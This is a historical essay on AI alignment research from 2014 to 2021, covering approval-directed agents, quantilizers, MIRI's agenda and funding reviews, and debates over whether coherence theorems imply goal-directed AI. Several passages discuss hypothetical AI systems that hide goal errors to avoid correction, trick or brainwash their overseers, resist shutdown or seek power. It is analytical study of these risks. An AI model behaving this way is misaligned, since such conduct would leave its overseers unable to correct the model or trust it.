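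In a comment below the list, a participant in MIRI's discussions went further, arguing that Yudkowsky's hardest problems concerned AIs that were not yet efficient, especially at predicting people. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI capable of inventing nanotechnology whose makers had forbidden it to model human minds in detail. Such an AI could carry out a plan without realizing that its operators would object. An AI that was efficient at predicting people would know they would object, although it might not care. The commenter suggested that inefficiency at prediction was also Yudkowsky's main reason for studying Vingean reflection. An AI that is poor at some kinds of prediction may misjudge its successor, so its makers would want a method of self-modification that works despite its errors.

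The commenter on the efficiency article also wrote that assuming an agent is smarter than people in every way makes the safety problem easier, and that many of their disagreements with Yudkowsky came from a willingness to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. A designer who makes that assumption can rely on the AI to understand an instruction at least as well as a graduate would. Without it, the designer has to prepare for an AI that is brilliant at engineering but poor at understanding people, and how such an AI fails will depend on what it has and hasn't learned.

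## 2014–2017: Machine-learning alternatives and a funder's comparison

Designers who can't count on an AI being efficient could instead change what it tries to do. In two proposals from this period, the AI doesn't search for the best outcome. Paul Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic came out of a MIRI workshop, suggested an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, suggested one that picks at random among the better actions a trusted person might take. Both designs suit systems that learn from people, and a major funder soon had to decide whether that kind of research was a better investment than MIRI's.

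### Approval-directed agents

In December 2014 Christiano described an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur considers each possible action, estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move it expects Hugh would rate highest, whereas a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, even if no human can see why. Arthur's play is therefore only as good as the weaker of its own judgment and Hugh's.

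In return for this limit, Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because correction would interfere with the goal. By contrast, if Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh can notice. Hugh also doesn't have to decide in advance what the far future should be like, because he judges actions as they come up. He can approve changes to Arthur's design, or even his own replacement by a wiser overseer.

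When Arthur is unsure how Hugh would rate an action, Hugh's ratings need to reflect how bad each result would be, not just which action is best. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge or take a longer route. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a crossing in which the bridge collapses 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.999 to 0.99, and Arthur takes it.

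This is an expected-utility calculation, and an observer could describe Arthur as maximizing ratings. But each rating applies to a single action, and Arthur isn't trying to bring about a future in which its ratings are high.

*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, written in 2026, explains why that matters for deception. An AI that wants Hugh's approval tomorrow might get it by tricking him into believing that it is honest. An AI that judges the plan as Hugh would today rejects it, because Hugh doesn't want to be tricked. The paper compares this second AI to someone who takes pride in being honest and would love to impress a mentor, but wouldn't lie to do it.

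No human could inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for Hugh. The 2026 post identifies two unsolved problems. First, the stand-in's judgments may differ from Hugh's. Second, if the AI is inventing new nanotechnology, even a perfect stand-in may be useless, because Hugh wouldn't understand the plans.

Christiano hoped to deal with both by improving Hugh and Arthur together. Hugh would first supervise an AI less capable than himself, then use it as an assistant when he supervised the next one. He developed this idea into a research program, iterated amplification. An overseer could review decisions thoroughly because he wouldn't have to review all of them. If an AI makes one decision a second and its overseer reviews one in 100,000, the overseer has more than a day for each review.

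In 2017 Taylor summarized the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, MIRI researchers who were wary of proposals of this kind. She thought their main worry was that the proposals were vague, and that old problems such as decision theory and ontology identification might come back once someone tried to make them precise. Taylor expected the proposals to avoid those problems, but she wouldn't have been too surprised if the proposals proved very messy to formalize.

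IssaRice, in *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, collects other objections. One is that taking the highest-rated action is still a search for the highest score. Imagine an AI that describes every possible action to a simulated Hugh and records his ratings. Among enough descriptions, there will be one that brainwashes him into giving full marks. Christiano had several answers:

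- The AI should consider one small action at a time, so that no single description has room for an elaborate manipulation.
- The overseer should be smarter than whatever is proposing the actions.
- The AI should also choose its own internal steps by approval. It would then never start looking for descriptions that fool Hugh, because he would disapprove of the search.

The brainwashing objection, like much of Yudkowsky's case against tool AI, is about a powerful search with an imperfect judge. It doesn't assume that other kinds of AI turn into maximizers. Another objection in IssaRice's collection comes closer to assuming this. To predict what a person would say, an AI may need internal machinery that plans and pursues goals, and that machinery might eventually overpower the approval-seeking layer around it. Arthur would then become goal-directed whatever its designers wanted. But this would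 happen because of what accurate prediction requires, and Arthur needn't have lost anything by its own standards.

Christiano himself doubted in 2014 that a search over possible AIs could produce an approval-directed agent if the searchers could observe only each AI's behavior. He later changed his mind and focused mainly on systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent. He and MIRI never settled their argument. AI Impacts' summary of a later interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, says only that they still had many messy disagreements that nobody had made precise.

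### Quantilizers

Taylor developed her proposal at MIRI, which announced her paper on "quantilizers" in November 2015. She wanted to keep the appeal of satisficing while avoiding the weakness Armstrong had found, that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer.

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction *q*, and a probability distribution over actions, γ, that its designers trust. For example, γ might give each action the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under γ. With *q* = 1, it imitates the human. As *q* shrinks, it becomes more like a maximizer.

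MIRI illustrated the need for this with an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. To put numbers on the example, suppose the AI's utility function counts only profit and γ contains 10,000 equally likely trading plans. The profits of 9,999 of them are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million. The last plan makes $11 million but crashes the market, costing everyone else $1 billion.

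| Method | Chance of a crash | Average profit | Expected cost of a crash | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the human (*q* = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $0.1 million | $4.9 million |
| Quantilize, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $9.5 million | $1 million | $8.5 million |
| Quantilize, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $10 million | about zero |
| Maximize profit | Certain | $11 million | $1,000 million | −$989 million |

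The 0.1-quantilizer has ten times the human's expected cost, and the 0.01-quantilizer a hundred times. These are the worst possible results. Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by about 1/*q*, so if *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's chance of taking action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) is at most γ(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c* that is never negative:

E[*c* | quantilizer] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E[*c* | γ]/*q*

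The designers don't need to know what the harm is, as long as they believe that actions drawn from the trusted distribution rarely cause it. Taylor also proved that, as *When to use quantilization* puts it, quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility if no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ.

Choosing *q* is harder. In the table, 0.1 is much better than 0.01, but only someone who knows how bad a crash would be can tell, and they could have included that in the utility function. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of MIRI's open problems, describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

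A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes decision rules including quantilizers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. Such a distribution doesn't reflect human caution, so sampling from its top fraction offers little protection if most of the high-scoring options involve gaining power.

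Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires the same bad decision three days in a row, and a human makes that decision with probability 1 in 100 each day. If the days are independent, the human's chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day may make the bad decision with probability 1 in 10, so its chance of disaster may be 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the human's. Choosing a whole three-day plan at once again limits the risk to ten times the human's, but the designers then need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans.

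Taylor answered the objection that a quantilizer might build a maximizer by arguing that handing a task to a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a human would hand the task over once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. Arbital's *Mild optimization* accepts this as the important new idea in her proposal, but *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

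Both can be right. The bound makes delegation unlikely if delegation is rare in γ. But engineers often run programs that search for the best answer, so such delegation would be common in a distribution learned from engineers. This is the only objection to quantilizers that depends on capable systems tending to become maximizers, and it requires self-modification or delegation rather than a money pump.

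The coherence argument would apply more directly if the quantilizer's own standard were profit. It would then be giving up $1.5 million on average by not choosing the crash plan, and training that rewarded only profit would push it toward that plan. If the standard includes the crash, the quantilizer avoids a huge loss. Arbital similarly interprets a quantilizer as choosing well for an agent that fears an adversary may have made some unlikely outcomes terrible. Optimization might therefore preserve or destroy the design, depending on what it rewards.

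*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises an objection about competition that is unrelated to coherence. It argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model that supplies its distribution to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it requires a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes an approximation that draws *N* samples from a model, such as a language model, and keeps the best. The chance that a particular bad answer appears among ten samples is at most ten times its chance of appearing in one, so the bound still holds. But if the model produces a good enough answer only once in a million attempts, a program will typically have to draw about a million samples to find it.

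### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

In July 2016 MIRI published its second technical agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems," by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It was about how to align advanced systems if they turned out to resemble the learning systems of the day. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had told his Stanford audience that coherence justified talking about utility functions instead of Q-learning.

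Several of the agenda's eight problems were about training. One was how a system could detect that its examples leave a category ambiguous, as with the smiling mechanical figures in Soares's work on value learning, and ask about it. Another was how to imitate a human reliably. A third, informed oversight, came from Christiano's research program. A system asked for an original story might copy one its overseer has never read, so the overseer needs a way to get the information the system has about its own work. A fourth was how to find "conservative" concepts, which would lead a system to make only typical examples of what people asked for, because unusual ones might be harmful in ways the training data didn't cover.

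The remaining problems were closer to MIRI's earlier work. They included measuring side effects, removing incentives to seize resources or resist shutdown, and "mild optimization," which covered quantilizers. Arbital's example of mild optimization is an AI that paints one car pink and then stops, unlike the cauldron-filling robot, which keeps pouring to make success slightly more certain.

Researchers could study some of these problems by experiment, but according to Arbital, mild optimization was probably not one of them. The main worry was that a mild optimizer would build or become a stronger one, which was hard to demonstrate in existing learning algorithms or a toy problem. Arbital therefore predicted that progress would come mainly from analyzing agents with unlimited computing power. Researchers interested in machine learning could still end up studying idealized agents, because nobody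 had a system in which to observe this failure.

By the middle of 2017, all the agenda's authors except Yudkowsky had left MIRI or gone on leave, and the institute put little further work into it. The lack of further work is weak evidence about what MIRI thought of the research, since a small institute may be unable to continue a project after losing three people from it. But MIRI clearly hadn't dismissed learning systems as a subject, since for about a year it planned to study them alongside its work on agent foundations.

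### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that grew out of Karnofsky's GiveWell, considered funding MIRI in 2016. It collected reviews of five of MIRI's papers on highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the first part of the 2014 agenda. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers.

Some reviewers thought the work novel and impressive in places, especially a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Overall, Open Philanthropy concluded that HRAD had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical research on the same problem. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative," and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if someone pursued them well. Despite strong reservations about the research, it gave MIRI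 $500,000.

A commenter later pointed out that the four advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all had backgrounds in machine learning or favored approaches based on it. Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have asked comparably skeptical advisers about its grant to the AI company OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Another commenter replied that few people outside MIRI knew its research better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Both points are fair. The reviews are good evidence that machine-learning experts saw little use for the papers, but weaker evidence that those experts were right.

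### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a fuller assessment of HRAD in 2017. He and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it, including conversations with MIRI, and he had often come away without clear reasons. His best version of the case was roughly that advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. On this argument, developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes in designing one. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so developers need that account first.

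Dewey compared this to basic science, where people such as Faraday and Einstein, bothered by the lack of an explanation, had found important truths that nobody could have predicted. The case rests on the value of fundamental understanding. It includes no mention of money pumps and no prediction that AIs will come to resemble expected-utility maximizers.

Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's argument, including its view that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying. But he doubted that a complete theory of ideal reasoning would apply to the first advanced systems. He had found no case of anyone using such a theory to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was hoping for much more than inspiration. He wrote that it might be possible to describe a neural network as an approximation of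 Solomonoff induction without learning anything about how the network would fail.

He also gave some weight, cautiously, to how few AI researchers supported HRAD. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, but it too had won few supporters among philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He found that explanation less convincing for HRAD, because AI researchers had taken an interest in other problems MIRI had raised, such as corrigibility.

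Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI, if HRAD matured while people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other alignment research. He had most hope for training systems to reason in ways that humans do or would approve of, an approach he based largely on Christiano's work. He argued that a system that reasoned only in steps people endorsed would be unlikely to reach a disastrous decision, even if it imitated human judgment imperfectly.

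Dewey thought a 10% chance was still enough reason to support some HRAD work. Few other funders would pay for it, he respected MIRI's staff, and he thought it would be wrong to put the chance that their view was correct as low as 1%. He considered MIRI's size about right for the purpose. Later that year, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called Dewey's version a decent summary of why the institute gave priority to HRAD, but he corrected the claim about minor mistakes. He said most flaws would be harmless, and a serious one would most likely leave the system either not working or misaligned in a way its developers could easily see but couldn't fix in time. He worried about early design choices that look small but are very hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming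 language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws.

Soares thought work on logical uncertainty could be worthwhile without preventing a specific disaster. He argued that any system that reasons about the physical world will be uncertain about what its beliefs imply, and that developers who understand how it handles this uncertainty will be better able to direct its reasoning at the right problems. Another MIRI reply listed failures that did shape its priorities, including a system that pursues a proxy that matches its designers' goals only while the system is weak. That failure requires strong optimization but not consistent preferences.

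The coherence argument was an obvious reply for Soares to make. Dewey's main objection was that theories of ideal agents might not describe real systems, and the argument is meant to show that advanced systems of every design will look like ideal agents. Soares instead pointed to the usefulness of Bayesian reasoning in machine learning and of Judea Pearl's work, which suggested to him that basic theory is worth pursuing in AI. This is strong evidence that the coherence argument wasn't his main reason for the research in 2017, though one reply on a discussion site can't rule out that it was among his reasons.

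A commenter questioned Dewey's comparison, suspecting that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticized it. The commenter also asked how an AI limited to reasoning that humans approve of could compete with one free to use any technique that works. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to criticize, since he was already writing code, and that many of its problems would appear in MIRI's approach too. For instance, Solomonoff induction has reliability problems much like those of trained networks. He thought this was a reason to work on the shared difficulties before those specific to MIRI's approach, such as decision theory.

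### Reasoning that designers understand and reasoning that systems learn

In 2017, after conversations with Soares and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, Taylor gave a different account of MIRI's motives. She distinguished a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers don't understand by default. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, the top level included a search through possible moves and the method that trained its networks. The computations a trained network used to suggest moves were subsystem reasoning.

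Taylor used "consequentialist reasoning" for the ability to predict the results of actions and plan accordingly, as people do when they carry out a project that takes years. She set out MIRI's main concern in five steps:

1. The first AIs able to change the world's course decisively will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, this reasoning won't be at the top level.
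3. It will therefore be in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Such a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
5. The first such AIs will therefore cause a catastrophe.

On this account, MIRI studied ideal agents because it expected learning algorithms to find the principles of good reasoning but leave them hidden inside a network. If researchers could work out those principles themselves, they might build an AI that used them explicitly at the top level.

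Cotton-Barratt was most skeptical of the first step. He expected early powerful systems to plan well only within certain domains, as AlphaGo did, though some domains might be broad enough for mistakes to be serious. He was also unsure that a learned goal would be random, since training might select for something reasonable. Another commenter asked why the argument needed the first step, because the remaining steps seemed to hold even if the AI's planning was narrow or exploitable. An agent that a money pump can exploit is incoherent, so on this reading the danger doesn't depend on the AI being coherent.

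Soares mostly accepted the account but changed its emphasis. He thought developers could build a very capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and feared that such an AI would be much harder to align. He said he would be noticeably less worried if they had to understand good reasoning first.

This explains why MIRI wanted a theory of reasoning but not why it chose the topics it did. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had clearly argued for studying decision theory and similar problems over, say, better ways to train systems that plan with a learned model of the world. She thought the choice came mostly from intuitions that were hard to put into words. Elsewhere she listed intuitions she thought sufficient to motivate agent foundations, and Soares confirmed that they were similar to some of his. They included the beliefs that confusing problems often have simple solutions and that training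 a network to do mathematics, for example, hides the puzzle of logical uncertainty inside the network without solving it.

Coherence theorems aren't on that list. Taylor wrote that work on the agenda often started from an expected-utility agent, one that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and then relaxed the assumptions to fit a realistic machine. She saw no clear argument that the problems this produced were part of what people needed to solve. She noted that humans may not have a utility function or a decision theory, and that an AI might be able to help them with their immediate aims without having either.

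## 2018–2021: Critics separate utility maximization from goal-directedness

Taylor had doubted that a helpful AI needs a utility function. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued instead that anything can be described as having a utility function, so describing an AI that way is no reason for alarm.

Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) accepts that a superintelligent AI will look to humans like an expected-utility maximizer. But Shah thought the dangers people attributed to maximizers came from goal-directed systems, which behave as if they are steering the world toward certain outcomes across many situations. His central point was that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, which Karnofsky had mentioned in passing in 2012.

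### A utility function for any behavior

Shah's construction starts from an agent's policy, a complete specification of what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. Write π(*h*) for the action that the policy gives after history *h*. The utility of taking action *a* at that point is:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*)

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 0 otherwise

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Over three steps, it twitches three times and gets a utility of 3. If it held still at any step, it would get at most 2, so twitching maximizes *U*. A robot that never moves and a robot that cleans the kitchen each maximize a different function built in the same way.

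A co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out that it needs a small repair. Suppose the robot's second twitch will knock it off a table and break it, but if it held still instead, someone would move it to safety and it could twitch ten more times. Following its policy earns 2, while holding still once earns 1 + 0 + 10 = 11. The repair is to give the agent nothing for any step after it departs from the policy. Holding still then earns only 1, so following the policy is again best.

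Shah's twitching robot could be a random number generator wired to a motor, with no goal of twitching. If it breaks, the utility function that fits its behavior is one that ranks breaking at that moment above everything else. By contrast, a superintelligent AI that tried to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its motors and secure a power supply, and Shah agreed that it would be a threat.

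An observer has to know the policy before writing down *U*, so *U* doesn't help predict anything. Nobody can exploit the robot either, because it has no preferences in the ordinary sense for a trader to use against it. Shah thought such an agent could even be intelligent, since it might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on what the agent does. He agreed that nobody would build one, but the theorems don't rule it out. He left for a later post the separate argument that people are likely to build goal-directed AI.

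The same reasoning applies to the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This small error would not cause a catastrophe. The warning is plausible when the agent has a goal and the error concerns a broad concept, such as what human happiness consists of.

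In a later comment, Shah described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to summarize choices compactly. Describing an agent's choices between every pair of ten outcomes takes 45 comparisons. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. If it also chooses between lotteries over those outcomes and satisfies the other axioms, ten numbers describe its choices between infinitely many lotteries. The theorem allows any ten numbers. Shah added that an argument for AI risk should work equally well in a universe without chance, where the AI could foresee everything. The axioms require little more than transitivity in that universe, and he didn't see how transitivity could lead to the conclusion that an AI would take over the world.

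One reply was based on physical limits. Most policies have no pattern, so an AI could follow such a policy only by looking up its response to each history in a table. For histories of 300 yes-or-no observations, the table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the atoms in the observable universe. Real AIs must therefore follow policies with a short description. This excludes nearly all of the policies that Shah's construction covers, but it still allows "always twitch", which has a very short description.

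### World-states and histories

Shah's utility function rates histories. Yudkowsky's examples make sense only if the agent cares about something narrower, such as the state of the world at a given moment. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examined both readings and found neither satisfactory. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, used the taxi rides to show the difference:

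| | Utility over world-states | Utility over histories |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent rates | A snapshot of the world | The whole sequence of states and actions |
| Paying $150 for a round trip that starts and ends in San Francisco | A loss, since the traveller could have had the same city and more money | No loss, if the traveller likes round trips |
| Wanting someone to read one's book every year for 1,000 years | Impossible to express | Possible to express |

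The book goal falls outside the first column because a single snapshot of the world may not show whether anyone read the book 400 years earlier, since records may be missing or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while wrongly believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises also care about the past. Defining goals over states therefore excludes many ordinary human goals, but if goals can be defined over whole histories, no observed behavior counts as a mistake.

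A commenter under Shah's essay suggested considering only utility functions over states that contain no record of past actions, since Yudkowsky seemed to have that setting in mind. Shah asked in reply why an AI would have such preferences. There might be good reasons, for example that people will want AIs that pursue goals. But someone who has such a reason to expect goal-directed AI doesn't need the theorem.

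Ngo thought that even the first column had little force once an observer tried to apply it to a real agent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's hypothetical choices at a single moment, between lotteries whose probabilities it knows. Yudkowsky's claim was about how agents with imperfect information behave over time. Ngo found several gaps between the two:

- An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything at all without breaking an axiom. A commenter answered that exact ties almost never occur if one draws utility functions at random from a continuous distribution, but agreed that ruling them out is a subjective choice.
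- An observer can excuse any finite series of actions by supposing that the agent began with strange enough beliefs. An AI that burned its own supplies might have been certain that fire would multiply them.
- The same state never comes back. After three taxi rides the traveller is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, the traveller has never faced the same choice twice.

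People ignore such differences in practice. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we think they have changed their mind, even though only the second offer comes with a memory of refusing the first. But the axioms don't specify which differences an agent may care about. To make Yudkowsky's claim substantial, one would have to restrict it to features humans consider important, and to agents that have reasonable starting beliefs and are not indifferent too often. Ngo thought that the mathematics no longer supported a claim with so many informal conditions. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the general argument.

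Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime participant in these debates, proposed a repair. Yudkowsky had expected the processes that produce an AI to remove behavior that counts as a loss by their criteria. So one could treat two histories as the same outcome if no such process is ever likely to distinguish between them. For example, nobody designing, training or selecting a robot is likely to care which random sequence of twitches it makes. All those sequences then belong to one outcome, and no utility function can single out the one the robot actually made.

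The repair gives the claim some content, but Ngo answered that the repaired claim depends on facts about what designers care about and what training processes select for. He argued that anyone with those facts could use them directly to predict an AI's goals, and he doubted that coherence would add much.

### How the assumption affected Shah's research

The coherence argument had influenced Shah's own work. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), he recalled that when he entered the field, he thought the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, so he worked on inferring people's values from their actions without knowing their biases. Other researchers had already proved that actions alone can't determine a person's values. For example, a chess player who loses may have been trying to win and played badly, or may have been trying to lose and played well.

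He attributed this choice of problem to his reading. Writers on AI risk assumed that any superintelligent AI would maximize some utility function over the long-term future. They often left this assumption unstated, so he did not notice that he could question it. In a companion post published two days earlier, he explained that if a superintelligent AI mathematically had to have a goal, the only way to make it safe would be to make that goal good. That belief had led him to study "ambitious value learning," the attempt to learn a utility function that a superintelligent AI could safely maximize.

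This is direct evidence that the coherence argument influenced what someone worked on. But the argument led Shah to a problem about learning from human behavior, which belongs more to machine learning than to agent foundations. He also had no role in choosing MIRI's topics, though he read its work.

In a discussion with Dai under Ngo's essay, Shah said that if any intelligent agent must maximize expected utility, then designers can influence a superintelligent AI only through its utility function, and they can reject any safety proposal that works another way. He believed this was why Yudkowsky had made the argument. Dai objected that Yudkowsky had himself listed ways the argument could fail, such as a powerful AI that can't modify itself, and thought it unfair to attribute to him an error he had explicitly avoided. Shah replied that these caveats were a tiny part of Yudkowsky's writing,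 and that many people in AI safety seemed to believe the stronger version of the argument whether or not Yudkowsky did.

Shah thought that dropping the assumption made several other kinds of AI worth studying. One kind takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It lets people give it a new instruction, even though this ends its work on the old one, because it understands that they wouldn't want it to resist. Such a system might learn and follow human norms, which Shah expected to be much easier to infer than human values. Another kind is corrigible AI in Christiano's sense. Shah said he didn't know how to build these systems, but that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

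One can redescribe each of these designs as maximizing something. For instance, the first might have the goal of following orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. Shah disliked such descriptions because they lead people to ask what happens if the goal is slightly wrong. He hoped that some designs would make safe behavior part of how the system reasons, with no separate utility function for designers to get wrong.

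### Bounded services and their competitors

Shah's other alternative came from Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could be many separate services, each with limits on its time and resources, instead of a single agent with plans for the world. He called this comprehensive AI services.

Shah gave the example of two systems that share a long project. The first spends an hour producing a plan. The second then spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. Each may be goal-directed within its hour, and even a perfect maximizer of its score for that hour, but neither has a goal that depends on what happens later. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, a service may act in the world, but it is limited by how far ahead its task extends.

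The coherence argument doesn't rule out short-term goals. An agent that maximizes a score for the next hour can satisfy every axiom, since none of them requires it to care about what happens after that. However, developers would have to keep the goals short-term. If training rewarded the services for their combined performance over many hours, one could describe the whole system as a single agent with a long-term goal, and it might start to behave like one.

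Dai doubted that alternatives of this kind were more promising overall. In a comment on Shah's post, he listed three advantages of goal-directed agents:

1. A body of theory already existed, which MIRI was extending, and it might one day allow researchers to reason rigorously about whether such agents are safe. Christiano and others were starting from scratch on a theory of corrigibility, and Dai didn't know if one was possible.
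2. Goal-directed agents are economically efficient by default. The alternatives would have to be both safe and efficient, and competition might turn them into approximations of goal-directed agents.
3. The alternatives mostly keep people in charge, so they inherit human weaknesses, such as vulnerability to manipulation and trouble cooperating.

Shah agreed with most of this but was more hopeful. He thought a decent informal solution would very likely be enough, and that there wasn't time for a formal one. He also argued that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, if its developers can be persuaded that the risk is real. He added that human weaknesses could affect an AI with a goal too, because the goal has to come from people. Dai answered that an AI could aim at what idealized humans would want, whereas real humans might be corrupted before they decided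 to defer to anyone wiser.

Dai's first point is a reason to study ideal agents even if advanced AIs could take other forms. That reason depends on how much theory is available for each kind of system. He added that a theory also makes informal thinking less confused, and that he found corrigible agents very confusing to think about by comparison.

Shah's view of the theorems didn't change, but he later came to expect more goal-directed AI because of how he thought it would be trained. When he wrote the posts, he didn't think that scaling up deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, would lead to human-level AI. He later thought it had a better chance, and that it would probably produce goal-directed systems.

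### The conditional reading

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. In a review of Shah's essay, she interpreted Yudkowsky as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematical model for such agents. She argued separately that these agents are worth studying because they are the main source of danger from AI, and because powerful ones with the right goals may be the most straightforward protection against the others.

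On this reading, Shah's twitching robot is irrelevant because it isn't goal-directed. But the theorems then give weaker support to the case for AI risk, since a separate argument is needed that advanced AI will have goals. Kosoy accepted this. She also thought that even the conditional claim "doesn't buy us much" without further restrictions on the utility function, and that the axioms were a poor setting for studying goal-directed behavior. In the learning theory she was developing, an agent's utility function and beliefs didn't fully determine what it would do. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions.

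Shah responded with the example of Google Maps, which plans well but doesn't try to preserve itself. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a map that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world. In Kosoy's view, any sufficiently sophisticated model would include the fact that resources and survival are useful. Shah's answer allows for a system that has such a model but doesn't act on that fact, such as one that finds plans for people to carry out. Kosoy thought that if people couldn't understand the plans, it made little difference who carried them out.

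She also defended work on strongly goal-directed agents as a simpler special case. She compared studying only weakly goal-directed systems to studying molecules without understanding atoms. This is a general argument for idealization, and it doesn't depend on any advanced AI coming close to the ideal.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, tried to connect the two concepts more tightly and suggested that a system is goal-directed if modeling it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict the twitching robot. A program that modeled the whole world, compared the results of every possible movement and then chose the twitch would be far longer and no more accurate. By contrast, most people can best predict a chess program by asking what they would do if they wanted to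 win.

Shah had considered a similar definition and thought it included too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops' behavior best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they have no reason to fear a takeover. A commenter replied that danger might increase with the strength of the optimizer in the best model, so a mouse could have goals without being dangerous. Another commenter objected that, in practice, researchers would have to work out how a proposed AI behaves before they could tell whether it is best modeled as a maximizer, and by then they could see directly whether it was likely to deceive them.

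A second group of answers added a premise about resources. As one commenter read it, the main theorem in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper on instrumental goals assumes that extra resources let the agent reach a strictly higher utility. The twitching robot doesn't meet that condition because nothing it could acquire would improve on the twitches it makes anyway. Alex Turner instead assigned rewards to states at random and proved that, for most of the resulting reward functions, a sufficiently farsighted optimal agent tends to keep more final states within reach. Reward functions that favor twitching are possible but rare. Turner acknowledged a possible objection, that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

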